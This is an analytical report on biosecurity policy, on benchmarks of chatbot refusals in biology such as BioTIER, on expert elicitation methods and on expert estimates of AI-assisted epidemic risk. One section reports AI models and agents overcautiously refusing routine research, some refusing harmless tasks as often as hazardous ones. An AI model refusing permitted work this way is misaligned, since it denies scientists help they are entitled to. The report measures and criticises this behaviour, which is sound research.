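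The policy could also create many small pauses. A scientist whose funded work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours. Stopping is sensible if the danger is real, but the policy sets no deadline for the funder to say whether the work can continue. With a two-week deadline, for example, the pause would still protect the public during the check, but a false alarm would not leave a research team idle for months.

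### AI models that refuse legitimate work

AI developers want chatbots to refuse dangerous requests about biology and answer harmless ones, and researchers have begun to measure how well they do both. The most detailed test is BioTIER, which Marshall and colleagues at SecureBio released in 2026. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 questions by hand. A publicly available model should refuse 398 of them and answer the other 144.

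The 52 models tested refused between 5.6 and 96.4 per cent of the risky questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 refusing the most. Most models answered over 98 per cent of the harmless questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 per cent, the lowest share. The harmless questions that the strictest models refused were mostly about subjects close to the dangerous ones, such as general biosafety, rather than ordinary biology.

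A student is therefore unlikely to have much trouble with most chatbots. A working virologist may have more, and BioTIER's headline figures do not fully reflect that. Of the 398 questions that a public model should refuse, 149 are about dual-use research that Marshall and colleagues think verified scientists should be able to ask about. Refusing them raises a model's score, but a scientist without special access still gets no answer.

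Another recent benchmark, which Marshall and colleagues discuss alongside their own, more closely resembles scientists' daily work. It tests AI agents on 61 routine research tasks from the published literature and 46 fictional tasks that look similar but conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and supporting software, agents refused 7 to 74 per cent of the routine tasks and 1 to 62 per cent of the hazardous ones. Many refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones.

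A filter can be too strict and too lax at once because it often relies on features of a request that have little to do with danger. Ordinary research on infectious disease contains many alarming words, while someone with bad intentions may describe a harmful project in neutral terms. In the agent benchmark, most refusals came from filters that the AI provider applied before the model began to reason about the task. Models that had room to reason showed some potential to recognise more of the real threats. Making a crude filter stricter or looser reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas better judgement of the whole task could reduce both.

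There is some evidence that developers can make models refuse more risky questions without making them less useful for harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, the share of risky BioTIER questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose by 28 percentage points, while the share of harmless ones it answered changed by no more than about two points. The results also show that safeguards are unstable. Over the same period, the share of risky questions refused fell by 15 points for GPT-5.5 and by 12 for Grok 4.20. A scientist or regulator still relying on the May results in July would have been misinformed about how these models behaved.

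Whether a filter is excessive depends on how much harm it prevents and how much each wrongful refusal costs, as well as on the number of wrongful refusals. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 requests are dangerous, and a filter stops six of them along with a tenth of the legitimate requests. It then blocks 999 legitimate requests to stop six dangerous ones. If each wrongful refusal wastes $50 of a scientist's time, the total cost is about $50,000. The filter would be worthwhile if stopping one dangerous request lowered the chance of a $1 trillion epidemic by more than about one in 120 million. If wrongful refusals instead led scientists to abandon useful work, at an average cost of $5,000 each, stopping one dangerous request would have to lower that chance by more than about one in 1.2 million.

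The benefit of a refusal also depends on whether it keeps the information from the person who asked. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* warns that even the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. This weakens the case for blocking large amounts of legitimate research on one company's model, but it does not justify removing the filter, particularly where that model is more capable than the open alternatives.

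BioTIER is a limited measure of either error. It uses single questions and records whether the model gave substantive information, not whether the answer was correct or would help anyone in a laboratory. The agent tasks are more realistic, but nobody has yet shown how much research the refusals delay or how often scientists continue with another model.

### Measured and predicted costs

Most of the harms that scientists attribute to restriction are predictions. Before the 2026 policy took effect, the American Society for Microbiology predicted that it would weaken preparations for outbreaks, which may prove correct. The number of suspended grants measures how much work stopped, but not what that work would have discovered.

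In the fiscal years 2022 to 2024, NIH awarded an average of 2,040 grants a year to projects with a foreign component. The average for 2025 and 2026 was 38 per cent lower, or about 775 fewer grants a year, according to The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad*. The fall followed a separate NIH rule of May 2025 that barred American universities from using an established scheme to pass grant money to overseas partners. Wider budget cuts contributed but cannot easily explain why grants with a foreign component fell by 49 per cent at the National Institute on Aging while domestic grants fell by 11 per cent.

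NIH had a real problem to address, because the Wuhan Institute of Virology had refused to cooperate with its American partner after the pandemic and investigators could not retrieve records of research that NIH had funded. But the rule also disrupted work unrelated to pathogens. An Italian engineer told The Economist that it may have delayed his device for delivering cancer drugs by up to two years. A restriction that broad is hard to defend as protection against epidemics. NIH could have made access to records a condition of funding and applied the strictest terms to pathogen research.

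The US Congress passed laws in 2001 and 2002 that led to tight controls on who may possess, use and transfer "select agents", a set of listed dangerous pathogens and toxins, according to *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*. *Pathogen Security* reports that the scientists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman later proposed that such controls might hinder research on countermeasures and so leave society more vulnerable. This harm is plausible, but their argument does not establish how large it is.

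Researchers can estimate the size of the rules' effect on research by comparing how much work each dollar produced before and after the rules were introduced. However, output per dollar could have fallen even without new rules, because funding for biodefence rose sharply after the anthrax attacks of 2001 and new laboratories take years to produce results. A fair test would compare research on listed pathogens with research on similar unlisted ones that received similar increases in funding. It would also account for scientists who moved to other subjects, where they may still do valuable work.

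Unlikely but large benefits deserve the same treatment as unlikely catastrophes. Suppose, as an invented example, that the suspended tuberculosis projects had a one in 1,000 chance of bringing forward by a year a treatment that would save 50,000 lives annually. Stopping them would then mean 50 fewer lives saved on average, a loss of about $440 million at the $8.75 million per life that Righetti uses. An official who counts a one in 1,000 chance of an epidemic but ignores an equal chance of a cure will restrict research too much, even if the estimate of the epidemic is accurate.

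On this reasoning, the open-ended suspension of low-risk bacterial and fungal projects looks excessive. Even people who favoured strict rules thought the evidence of danger was weak, and NIH could have allowed exceptions with little downside. Filters that block routine analyses more often than concealed hazards also look excessive, though developers may struggle to replace them quickly.

### The dispute over the ban itself

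The ban on the most dangerous experiments is harder to judge. Bhattacharya and the American Society for Microbiology disagree about whether this research helps to prevent or control pandemics. If it never does, even a tiny risk of an accident justifies a ban. If it sometimes leads to better vaccines or earlier warnings, the case for a ban depends on how often it does and on whether scientists could learn the same things by safer methods. Neither side has offered an estimate that the other accepts.

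The policy acknowledges that some research will contribute to medical countermeasures, and says reviewers should weigh this benefit against the possible harm. But once a project meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, it is banned whatever its benefits. A government could defend this as a simple rule for the worst cases if it were confident of its definition. Because this definition is so loose, it would be safer to let the review board approve an exception when the evidence of benefit is strong and no safer method exists.

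A ban also reduces risk only to the extent that the research stops. Universities that receive federal money may still do the research with private funding, but they must report it each year. Laboratories with no federal funding are exempt from the policy, though the government encourages them to adopt similar safeguards. A working group is to consider rules for private research. If dangerous experiments move to the exempt laboratories before the group finishes, the ban could set back federally funded science considerably without making the public much safer.

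NIH is meanwhile trying a more selective approach to everyday laboratory safety. A draft policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would fill gaps in the current biosafety rules by extending them from genetically altered material to all biohazards. It would also cut paperwork for low-risk research, where the rules achieve little. Whether the policy works will depend on how well biosafety committees can distinguish research that needs more control from research that needs less. The broad definitions of 2025 and 2026 left the same judgement to others.

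## How structured expert elicitation works

When research can't settle how large a risk is, officials usually ask experts. An informal meeting is a poor way to do this, because people can interpret a vague question differently and one confident person can sway the rest. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for obtaining, testing and combining experts' numerical judgements and their uncertainty. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, considers it a potentially valuable addition to other evidence for public policy. But as Morgan warns in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, it is not a low-cost substitute for research, and is most useful when a decision can't wait for the research to finish.

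### Asking a question that can be checked

The organisers first define an event precisely enough that people could later agree whether it had happened. "Will AI cause a biological disaster?" is too vague. "Will an epidemic that began with a human action kill at least 100,000 people in 2028?" is better, but someone must still decide whether a human action started the epidemic. Scientists and governments still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, so the organisers should also say who will decide, by when, and how to resolve the question if the cause remains unknown.

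If a question is loosely worded, experts who believe the same thing may give different numbers. A common sign is that their estimates differ even though their written reasons agree. Using words instead of numbers makes this worse. Morgan reports that when senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency put probabilities on words proposed for its cancer guidelines, the lowest probability they associated with "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000 among them.

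The organisers then break the event into parts that experts can judge separately. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the yearly harm from one kind of misuse as

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

If an attempt has several stages, they estimate the chance of passing each one, assuming the attacker has passed the earlier ones. They used their own illustrative figures for cyberattacks, and say a mature version would use figures from a structured elicitation, among other sources. For biology, they found the evidence too limited to support a numerical threshold.

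Asking experts to estimate the frequency of attempts and the chance of success separately can reveal disagreements that don't show in their estimates of the overall risk. Suppose Alice expects one serious attempt every ten years, with a 1 per cent chance of success, while Ben expects one a year with a 0.1 per cent chance. Both put the yearly risk at about 0.1 per cent. If a new study convinced them that AI had raised the chance of success to 2 per cent, Alice's estimate of the yearly risk would rise to 0.2 per cent and Ben's to 2 per cent.

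A poor breakdown may leave out a route to harm or treat linked stages as independent. The organisers can check for such mistakes by also asking experts for an overall estimate directly. If it differs greatly from the product of the parts, they should show the expert both figures and ask which needs to change. Experts can also criticise the breakdown before they estimate anything. The seven-step procedure in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* allows for this by including questions about a model's structure and assumptions.

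### Choosing and briefing the experts

Morgan says that an expert panel should cover the range of responsible judgement in a field. The organisers therefore need people from every major school of thought, rather than the representative sample an opinion poll would use. For AI and biology, that means virologists, specialists in terrorism and people who test AI models, including some who think the danger is exaggerated.

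Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, report that the average of experts' estimates becomes fairly stable with five to twelve experts. In a smaller group, one unusual answer strongly affects the result, while each person beyond twelve adds little. They also report that neither credentials nor recommendations from colleagues predict how well someone judges uncertain facts. Organisers therefore have little reason to invite only famous scientists, and some reason to add generalists with a good forecasting record. IFP's *Can policymakers trust forecasters* describes a comparison in which amateur forecasters did 10 per cent better than expert analysts, though the difference was not statistically significant.

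Expert panels are often narrow because a narrow panel is more convenient. *Opening the research agenda for selection of hot spots* describes a Belgian project to choose sites for research on pollution in people's bodies. The organisers wanted independent outside experts, but the project's own natural scientists pushed to assess the public health questions themselves, partly because it would be easier. A panel may be too narrow if its members give similar answers for the same reasons before any discussion. Organisers can check by recalculating the result with each professional group left out in turn. If the result changes a lot, they should tell readers that it depends on who accepted the invitation.

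All the experts should receive the same evidence, including studies that point in different directions. A briefing on the Active Site trial that mentioned only "no significant difference" would tend to lower their estimates of AI's effect, while one that mentioned only the estimated 1.4-fold benefit would tend to raise them. Experts need both results, along with the wide range of uncertainty around the 1.4-fold estimate. Numbers in the briefing can also influence answers to unrelated questions. If answers cluster around a figure that the organisers used only as an example, that figure has probably influenced them.

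### Private estimates and a second round

Each expert then answers alone, giving a range as well as a best estimate. Because people tend to start from one number and adjust too little, a bias called anchoring, Morgan asks for the extremes first and the best estimate last. In one of his examples, he asks a colleague for the longest time a drive to the airport could take in normal traffic. The colleague says 45 minutes, then remembers a trip that took 60 and raises the limit to 65.

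A range is harder to interpret when experts estimate the probability of a single event. The event will either happen or not, so nobody can later check whether its "true" probability was inside the range. Hanea and colleagues still recommend asking for a range, because it makes experts consider how they might be wrong, but they would use only the best estimate in further calculations. They admit that researchers have not tested this benefit enough.

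Experts also need a way to decline a question. In an elicitation about two flame retardants, participants objected that they could report "very low confidence" but not "I don't know", according to *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*. Without that option, a guess from someone outside the field can look like a cautious expert judgement.

The organisers then show everyone the group's anonymised answers and the reasons for them. The reasons are essential because the average alone shows experts that others disagree but not why. Morgan often brings a junior researcher who has recently reviewed the literature and can point out results that conflict with an expert's answer. Sometimes the expert has forgotten the work and changes the estimate. More often the expert knows the work but distrusts the measurements, and the organisers learn what the disagreement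 is about.

The experts then answer again in private. A changed answer is useful if the expert has learned something, but some experts will move towards the middle only to avoid standing out. The organisers can ask each expert to explain any change. If many answers change and few experts can explain why, the second round has probably produced conformity.

### How four protocols treat disagreement

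The Delphi method is one of the oldest formal procedures, and many later ones borrow from it. The table compares it with IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), SHELF (the Sheffield elicitation framework), and the classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues introduced in the 1980s.

| Protocol | Contact between experts | Treatment of remaining disagreement | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
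| Delphi | Anonymous answers and comments over several rounds | Organisers usually report the middle answer and the spread | Experts drift towards the middle |
| IDEA | Private estimates, a discussion, then new private estimates | Organisers combine the final answers mathematically | Discussion makes everyone repeat the same mistake |
| SHELF | Private estimates, then a discussion led by a facilitator | The group tries to agree on one set of probabilities | A forceful member shapes the agreement |
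| Classical model | Experts can work entirely alone | Experts who do better on test questions get more weight | The test questions do not resemble the real one |

In SHELF, the facilitator asks the group what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. An expert can accept the group's answer while privately holding another view. If the group cannot agree, more recent versions of SHELF average the differing opinions, according to Hanea and colleagues.

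Nobody can yet say which protocol is best. Hanea and colleagues know of no experiment large enough to compare IDEA, SHELF and the classical model reliably. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found that the recommendations on almost every choice of method had little empirical support. For AI-enabled biology, IDEA looks the most suitable starting point because experts can exchange reasons without having to agree, though it has not been shown to be more accurate.

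### Calibration and informativeness

An expert is well calibrated if events they give a 90 per cent chance happen about 90 per cent of the time, and if their 90 per cent ranges contain the true answer about as often. An expert is informative if their ranges are narrow. A good expert is both, since anyone can be right by saying that a success rate lies between 0 and 100 per cent.

Suppose three experts give 90 per cent ranges for the success rates in ten unpublished laboratory studies. The organisers know the results, but the experts do not.

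| Expert | Typical range | True answers inside | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 to 95 per cent | 10 of 10 | 0.61 | 0.2 | 11 per cent |
| Well informed | 20 to 40 per cent | 9 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 89 per cent |
| Overconfident | 28 to 32 per cent | 3 of 10 | 0.00001 | 3.0 | Almost none |

In this simplified version, the calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would fall at least as far from the expected nine out of ten as the expert being scored. A perfectly calibrated expert would have about one chance in 110,000 of capturing three or fewer of the ten true values. The information scores are invented. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, so the overconfident expert gets almost no weight despite giving narrow ranges.

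The classical model works in much the same way, but experts usually give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and the score reflects how often the true value falls into each of the ranges these percentiles mark out. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) say the method was an important aid to decisions during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

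Testing experts seems worthwhile because many do badly. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. But a method that weights experts by their answers to some questions will score well on those same questions, so Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested whether the weights also worked on questions not used to set them.

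Researchers could seldom check the estimates that mattered, because the true values rarely become known. They split each study's test questions, used about 80 per cent of them to set the experts' weights, and scored the combined answers on the rest. They repeated this for every possible split of that size. The weighted combination had a better overall score than a simple average of the experts in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that one-sided would occur about once in 1,000 tries.

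The weighted combination's advantage over the simple average came entirely from narrower ranges. On questions held back from the weighting, it was about twice as informative, but its calibration score was about three-quarters as high. Its overall score was typically about 1.4 times as high, compared with 3.4 times when the same questions were used for both weighting and testing. Results varied widely between studies, and weighting improved the score more than sevenfold in one but cut it by more than half in another.

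These results support weighting when the organisers have good test questions and want a narrow range. They support it less when missing the true value would be very harmful, as it could be for an epidemic, because the simple average was better calibrated. Good test questions are also hard to find for this subject, because an expert who predicts laboratory results well may know little about how many people want to cause an epidemic.

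### Combining the answers

Suppose five experts put the yearly probability of an AI-assisted epidemic at 0.01, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 5 per cent. The organisers could combine these answers in at least three ways. They could take the mean, which is the sum divided by five, or the median, which is the middle answer. They could also take the geometric mean of odds, by converting each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplying the five odds together, taking the fifth root and converting the result back into a probability.

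| Rule | Combined answer | If the lowest answer were one in a billion | If the highest answer were 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.28 per cent | 1.28 per cent | 2.28 per cent |
| Median | 0.3 per cent | 0.3 per cent | 0.3 per cent |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.28 per cent | 0.028 per cent | 0.32 per cent |

The mean is the right choice if officials follow the expected-value rule and find all five experts equally credible, but one person can determine the result. If the expert at 5 per cent left before the second round, the mean would fall to 0.35 per cent without anyone changing their mind, so the organisers should compare rounds using only estimates from people who took part in both.

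The median is defensible when the organisers suspect that some extreme answers are mistakes or attempts to influence policy. It can also hide a serious warning, since it would still be 0.3 per cent if the two experts with the highest estimates had both said 50 per cent.

The geometric mean of odds suits experts who think in multiples, such as "ten times less likely". When probabilities are small, an answer ten times higher than the others shifts the result by about the same factor as one ten times lower. But an absurdly low answer can greatly lower the combined probability, and a single answer of zero makes it zero.

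The organisers should choose the rule for combining answers before they see any, because an analyst who chose it afterwards could use it to determine the policy. In one version of the earlier safeguards example, where the action threshold was 0.6 per cent, the safeguards would be justified under the mean but not under the median or the geometric mean of odds.

Combining ranges requires similar care. Suppose one expert expects between one and three serious attempts in a decade, and another expects between seven and nine. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives four to six, which both think unlikely. Averaging their probabilities instead leaves some probability on both original ranges. Colson and Cooke report that averaging the ends, or other matching percentiles, gave statistically inaccurate results in 18 of the 33 studies.

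Whichever rule they use, the organisers should publish the spread of estimates. For the five experts, they could report a median of 0.3 per cent, an interquartile range of 0.1 to 1 per cent and a full range of 0.01 to 5 per cent. The interquartile range measures how much the experts disagree, not how unsure each one is. If all five had answered 0.3 per cent, its width would be zero even if they were all guessing.

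A published consensus can also hide disagreement. For *80 questions for UK biological security*, Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues (2021) brought together 41 people from science, government and other fields to set research priorities. Participants voted anonymously, then met to choose the final list. The paper describes the outcome as a consensus, but adds that some participants may not endorse every question. Publishing the votes would have shown how much support each question had.

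### Limits of expert judgement

The ranges experts give for uncertain quantities are usually too narrow. Morgan summarises 21 studies in which people answered more than 10,000 questions with ranges that should have missed the true value only 2 per cent of the time. In typical studies of this kind, such ranges miss it 20 to 45 per cent of the time. Specialists make the same mistake in their own subjects. For more than two decades, physicists' recommended range for the speed of light did not include the value accepted today.

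Structured procedures can reduce experts' overconfidence, but they cannot supply knowledge the experts lack. Morgan warns that people may know a great deal about a subject without being able to predict it, especially when the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. For example, a virologist may have good grounds for judging whether a laboratory task is difficult, but perhaps nobody has good grounds for predicting how many people will attempt an attack. Organisers should allow a panel to say when it has no sound basis for a prediction.

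A calculation can also make estimates look more precise than they are. The geometric mean of odds in the example is 0.275 per cent to three significant figures, but the experts' answers differ by a factor of 500. Reporting the result as "about 0.3 per cent, with answers from 0.01 to 5 per cent" gives readers a much better idea of what the panel knows.

Morgan generally prefers to show the experts' answers separately, particularly when they have different theories of how something works. Suppose one expert thinks that each person infected with a new virus would infect 0.5 others on average, while another thinks 1.5. The outbreak would die out if the first expert is right and grow if the second is. Averaging their estimates gives 1.0, a borderline outbreak that neither expects. Analysts should therefore work out the consequences of each estimate before they consider an average.

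### Difficulties with AI and biology

Very small probabilities are hard to express and even harder to test. If a questionnaire accepts only whole percentages, an expert who thinks a risk is 0.1 per cent has to answer 0 or 1, so the organisers should also accept answers such as "one in 1,000". Testing such estimates takes a great many events, which is also why decades without a deliberate pandemic are weak evidence about small yearly risks. Suppose an expert gives each of many unrelated events a 0.1 per cent chance. Even if none of them happened, it would take about 300 events to make a true probability of 1 per cent implausible at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

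Secrecy means that experts cannot all see the same evidence. Intelligence agencies do not publish everything they know about plots, and Vaccaro and colleagues point out that AI developers often release only brief summaries of their red-teaming. One solution is to have experts with security clearance give estimates before and after they see the secret material. Officials could then publish how much the estimates changed without revealing the evidence, unless the size of the change was itself sensitive. Outsiders would still have to trust that the secret evidence was sound.

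Panels may also draw too heavily on one community. People who choose to work on preventing engineered epidemics probably consider such epidemics more likely than other scientists do, while biologists whose research would face restrictions have a reason to play down the danger. Either group could be right, so the organisers should invite both and publish their answers separately. They should also report how many people from each group declined, because those who think the exercise is pointless may not take part.

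Finally, the discussion can be hazardous. An expert who thinks an attack would be easy could best persuade the others by explaining how to do it, but that explanation would itself create dangerous information. Organisers can ask for reasons in general terms, such as whether skill or equipment is the main obstacle, and have a biosecurity specialist check written comments before anyone else sees them. These precautions make the elicitation safer but weaker, because the other experts cannot fully test an argument without its details.

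### What narrowing the gap can mean

Experts' answers may move closer together because discussion clears up a misunderstanding. If one expert gives a risk of 1 per cent per decade and another gives 0.1 per cent per year, they believe almost the same thing even though their numbers differ tenfold. Singh, Sinner and colleagues (2017), in *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, found a similar problem when they asked experts about threats to two bays in New Zealand. Some named farming and others named forestry or land clearing, but many were worried about the sediment that all these activities wash into the sea.

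Experts may also learn from one another. In the New Zealand study, specialists in marine recreation added sediment to their list of five main threats only after hearing from experts on fisheries and biodiversity.

Experts sometimes learn from discussion why they disagree, even though their overall estimates don't move closer together. Two experts who put the risk at 0.1 and 1 per cent might find that they agree about how likely an attempt is to succeed and disagree only about how many people will try. Officials would then know that another laboratory trial would do little to settle the disagreement, but that better intelligence might.

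The remaining possibility is that people merely conform. Singh and colleagues suggest looking at the experts' ranges as well as their best estimates.

| Best estimates | Ranges | What Singh and colleagues would suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Closer together | Narrower | Groupthink, in which members stop questioning one another |
| Closer together | Wider | Experts understand the problem better and have challenged one another |
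| Further apart | Narrower | Rival camps have become more certain |
| Further apart | Wider | The discussion has shaken everyone's confidence |

One study compared the answers of 14 experts before and after a workshop. Their best estimates moved closer together and their ranges became wider, which the researchers took as evidence against groupthink. This is encouraging, but there was no control group, so extra time to think could have produced the same changes. Closer estimates and narrower ranges also don't always indicate groupthink, because strong new evidence should have the same effect.

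Organisers can better tell why estimates change after a discussion by having some experts answer twice without one. They can also ask everyone again in private a few weeks later. Experts who learned something should mostly keep their new estimates, while those who changed only to fit in may return to their old ones.

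## What expert panels have estimated about AI and biological risk

Researchers have asked several expert panels about AI and biological risk, and the published central estimates range from 0.1 per cent to 21 per cent. Much of that gap comes from differences in the questions. One study concerned epidemics started by a few people in a single year, while another covered any catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks within five years. Only two of the studies estimated the probability of an epidemic, and they share an author.

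### The Forecasting Research Institute study

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity between December 2024 and February 2025. They recruited the experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of engineering biology researchers, major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. They also questioned 22 superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts, who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

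According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 27 of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Another 11 reported expertise only in biosecurity, and eight only in laboratory biology. The panel may have leaned towards high estimates because it included so many biosecurity specialists. The superforecasters are a partial check on this, because they came from outside the field and their results were similar.

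Each participant estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again under thirteen scenarios, each assuming that AI had shown a particular ability. These later estimates are conditional forecasts, which are probabilities given on the assumption that a stated event has happened.

| Assumption | Median expert's yearly probability | Equivalent to one epidemic every |
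|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 per cent | 333 years |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 per cent | 67 years |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25 per cent | 80 years |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but safeguards are in place | 0.4 per cent | 250 years |

The experts gave a higher estimate for the written test than for the influenza scenario, which is odd. A top score shows that a model can answer questions about laboratory problems, whereas the influenza scenario assumes that beginners succeed in the laboratory. The difference may be noise, but some other scenarios also raised the median by a similar amount. Perhaps the experts had a general sense that very capable AI would make an epidemic several times more likely, rather than a separate estimate for each ability. If so, the rough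 multiple deserves more trust than the ranking of the scenarios.

The 0.4 per cent estimate assumed that AI companies would keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's refusals. It also assumed that major economies would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The institute's headline finding omits the private weights, although a ban on open release would be the most burdensome safeguard for many researchers. By late 2026 the United States, the European Union, Britain and China all still lacked such a screening law, so the conditions for the estimate had not been met.

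In that scenario, the safeguards would cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points, or nearly 90 per cent of the 0.95 points that AI had added. Some of that reduction may come from risks that existed before AI, because screening would also stop some people who never used it. The figure is therefore not the share of AI-assisted attacks that the safeguards would block. Governments also cannot use the combined figure to decide which safeguard to adopt first.

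The institute shows a 95 per cent confidence interval around each median. That interval indicates how much the median might change with another sample of similar experts, not how much the experts disagreed. In a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute about nearly the same event, the middle half of forecasts ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, which gives a better idea of the disagreement.

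### Righetti's model

Righetti, a co-author of the first study, also built an estimate from separate parts. His event is an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years and was started deliberately by one to five people who were not acting for a state or a terrorist organisation. He drew on past cases, interviews, comparisons with other rare events and data from the first study's survey. His model has six parameters:

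1. the number of people with a given level of scientific training
2. the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
3. the chance that someone would catch or stop them
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that a release would grow into an epidemic
6. the number of deaths in such an epidemic

The model uses the first four parameters to estimate the yearly chance of an attack by each of three groups, from biologists with doctorates to people without a science degree. It adds the three estimates, then multiplies the total by the fifth parameter to get the yearly chance of an epidemic, and multiplies that by the sixth to get deaths.

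Righetti then assumed that AI had passed two tests and that no new safeguards had been added. In the first test, a controlled trial, AI had raised the share of science graduates who could complete the laboratory work by 10 percentage points. In the second, it had helped graduates write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rated as satisfactory. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed his model and gave their own estimates. The ranges in brackets run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

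| Estimate | Without the AI abilities | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance, Righetti | 0.15 per cent (0.02 to 1.4) | 1.0 per cent (0.15 to 13) |
| Yearly chance, median reviewer | 0.1 per cent (0.01 to 1) | 0.6 per cent (0.1 to 3.3) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, median reviewer | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

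Righetti estimates that AI increases the number of people able to carry out an attack elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people have less training than specialists, and he thinks they are less likely to attempt an attack. He also assumes that AI would double the share of less-trained people who try, because success would seem more likely. Without this assumption, the estimated increase in risk would be smaller.

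The six subject experts expected AI to create far fewer capable people. Their median estimate rose from 75,000 to 350,000, which largely explains why they thought the risk would increase less. But in a further scenario, where AI also helped to discover new dangerous viruses, the median expert estimated 68,000 expected deaths a year, higher than Righetti's 52,000.

The Active Site trial found no sign that mid-2025 models had passed the laboratory test in Righetti's scenario. Its margin of error did not rule out an increase of almost 11 percentage points on the three core tasks, but those tasks are easier to complete than the whole process.

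GovAI's web page for Righetti's report gives an increase from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. This matches his reviewers' medians rather than the estimates in the full report, so people who quote the model need to know which version they are using.

### Why the medians do not multiply

Righetti's central figure is a 0.15 per cent chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people. That would mean 3,750 expected deaths a year, but he reports 2,000. The two death estimates differ because they are different kinds of average.

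Righetti used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picked a value for each parameter from its range, multiplied the values together and repeated the process 100,000 times. The figure of 2,000 deaths is the median result. The 2.5 million is closer to a mean, which the largest epidemics pull upwards. His range for deaths runs from 100,000 to 10 million. If the possible death tolls follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the median is only 1 million. Multiplying that by 0.15 per cent gives 1,500 deaths, which is much closer to his result.

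The expected-value rule requires a mean, but the report gives medians. If the simulated results are also log-normal, their mean is about four times their median. An official who follows the rule should then count about 8,000 deaths a year without the AI abilities and nearly 60,000 with them, instead of 2,000 and 14,000. Calling the medians "expected deaths" is therefore misleading, and it makes the case for safeguards look weaker than the model implies.

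Group medians can be even harder to interpret. When the six subject experts considered the two AI abilities, their median probability of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent, but their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Possibly no single expert held both views, because the experts in the middle on probability may not be in the middle on deaths. This is another reason to work through each expert's figures before combining them.

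### Which inputs drive the disagreement

Some of Righetti's inputs are much less certain than others. The table compares the top and bottom of his 90 per cent ranges before AI acquires the new abilities.

| Input | Range | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 23,000 to 405,000 | 18 |
| Trained biologists who would try in a year | 0.03 to 3 per million | 100 |
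| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 10 to 40 per cent | 4 |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 100,000 to 10 million | 100 |

The greatest uncertainty is about how many skilled people want to cause an epidemic and how deadly it would be. Laboratory trials measure neither.

The reviewers' answers became more uncertain with each step towards real harm. The group's typical high estimate was about ten times its typical low estimate for the number of people, 100 times for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 times for expected deaths. On several inputs, two reviewers gave 90 per cent ranges that did not overlap, so each thought the other's whole range unlikely.

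The narrow range for whether a release would become an epidemic hides another dispute. Righetti found that survey answers on whether a suitable virus was already known clustered around two opposite views. Some respondents who were nearly certain had pointed to past pandemics, even though a population with immunity might now resist the same virus. Other respondents were unsure whether to allow for public health measures. He therefore gave the survey little weight on this point and relied more on private conversations with experts. That may well have improved the estimate, but outsiders cannot check it.

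The reviewers' broad agreement with Righetti is also weaker support than it seems. They read a draft of his reasoning before giving their own figures, and he acknowledges that this could have anchored them. He chose the experts partly for their differing views, but the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters because they had given high-quality answers in the first study. The two studies share an author, some data and some forecasters, so neither independently confirms the other.

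### A broader panel on AI risks

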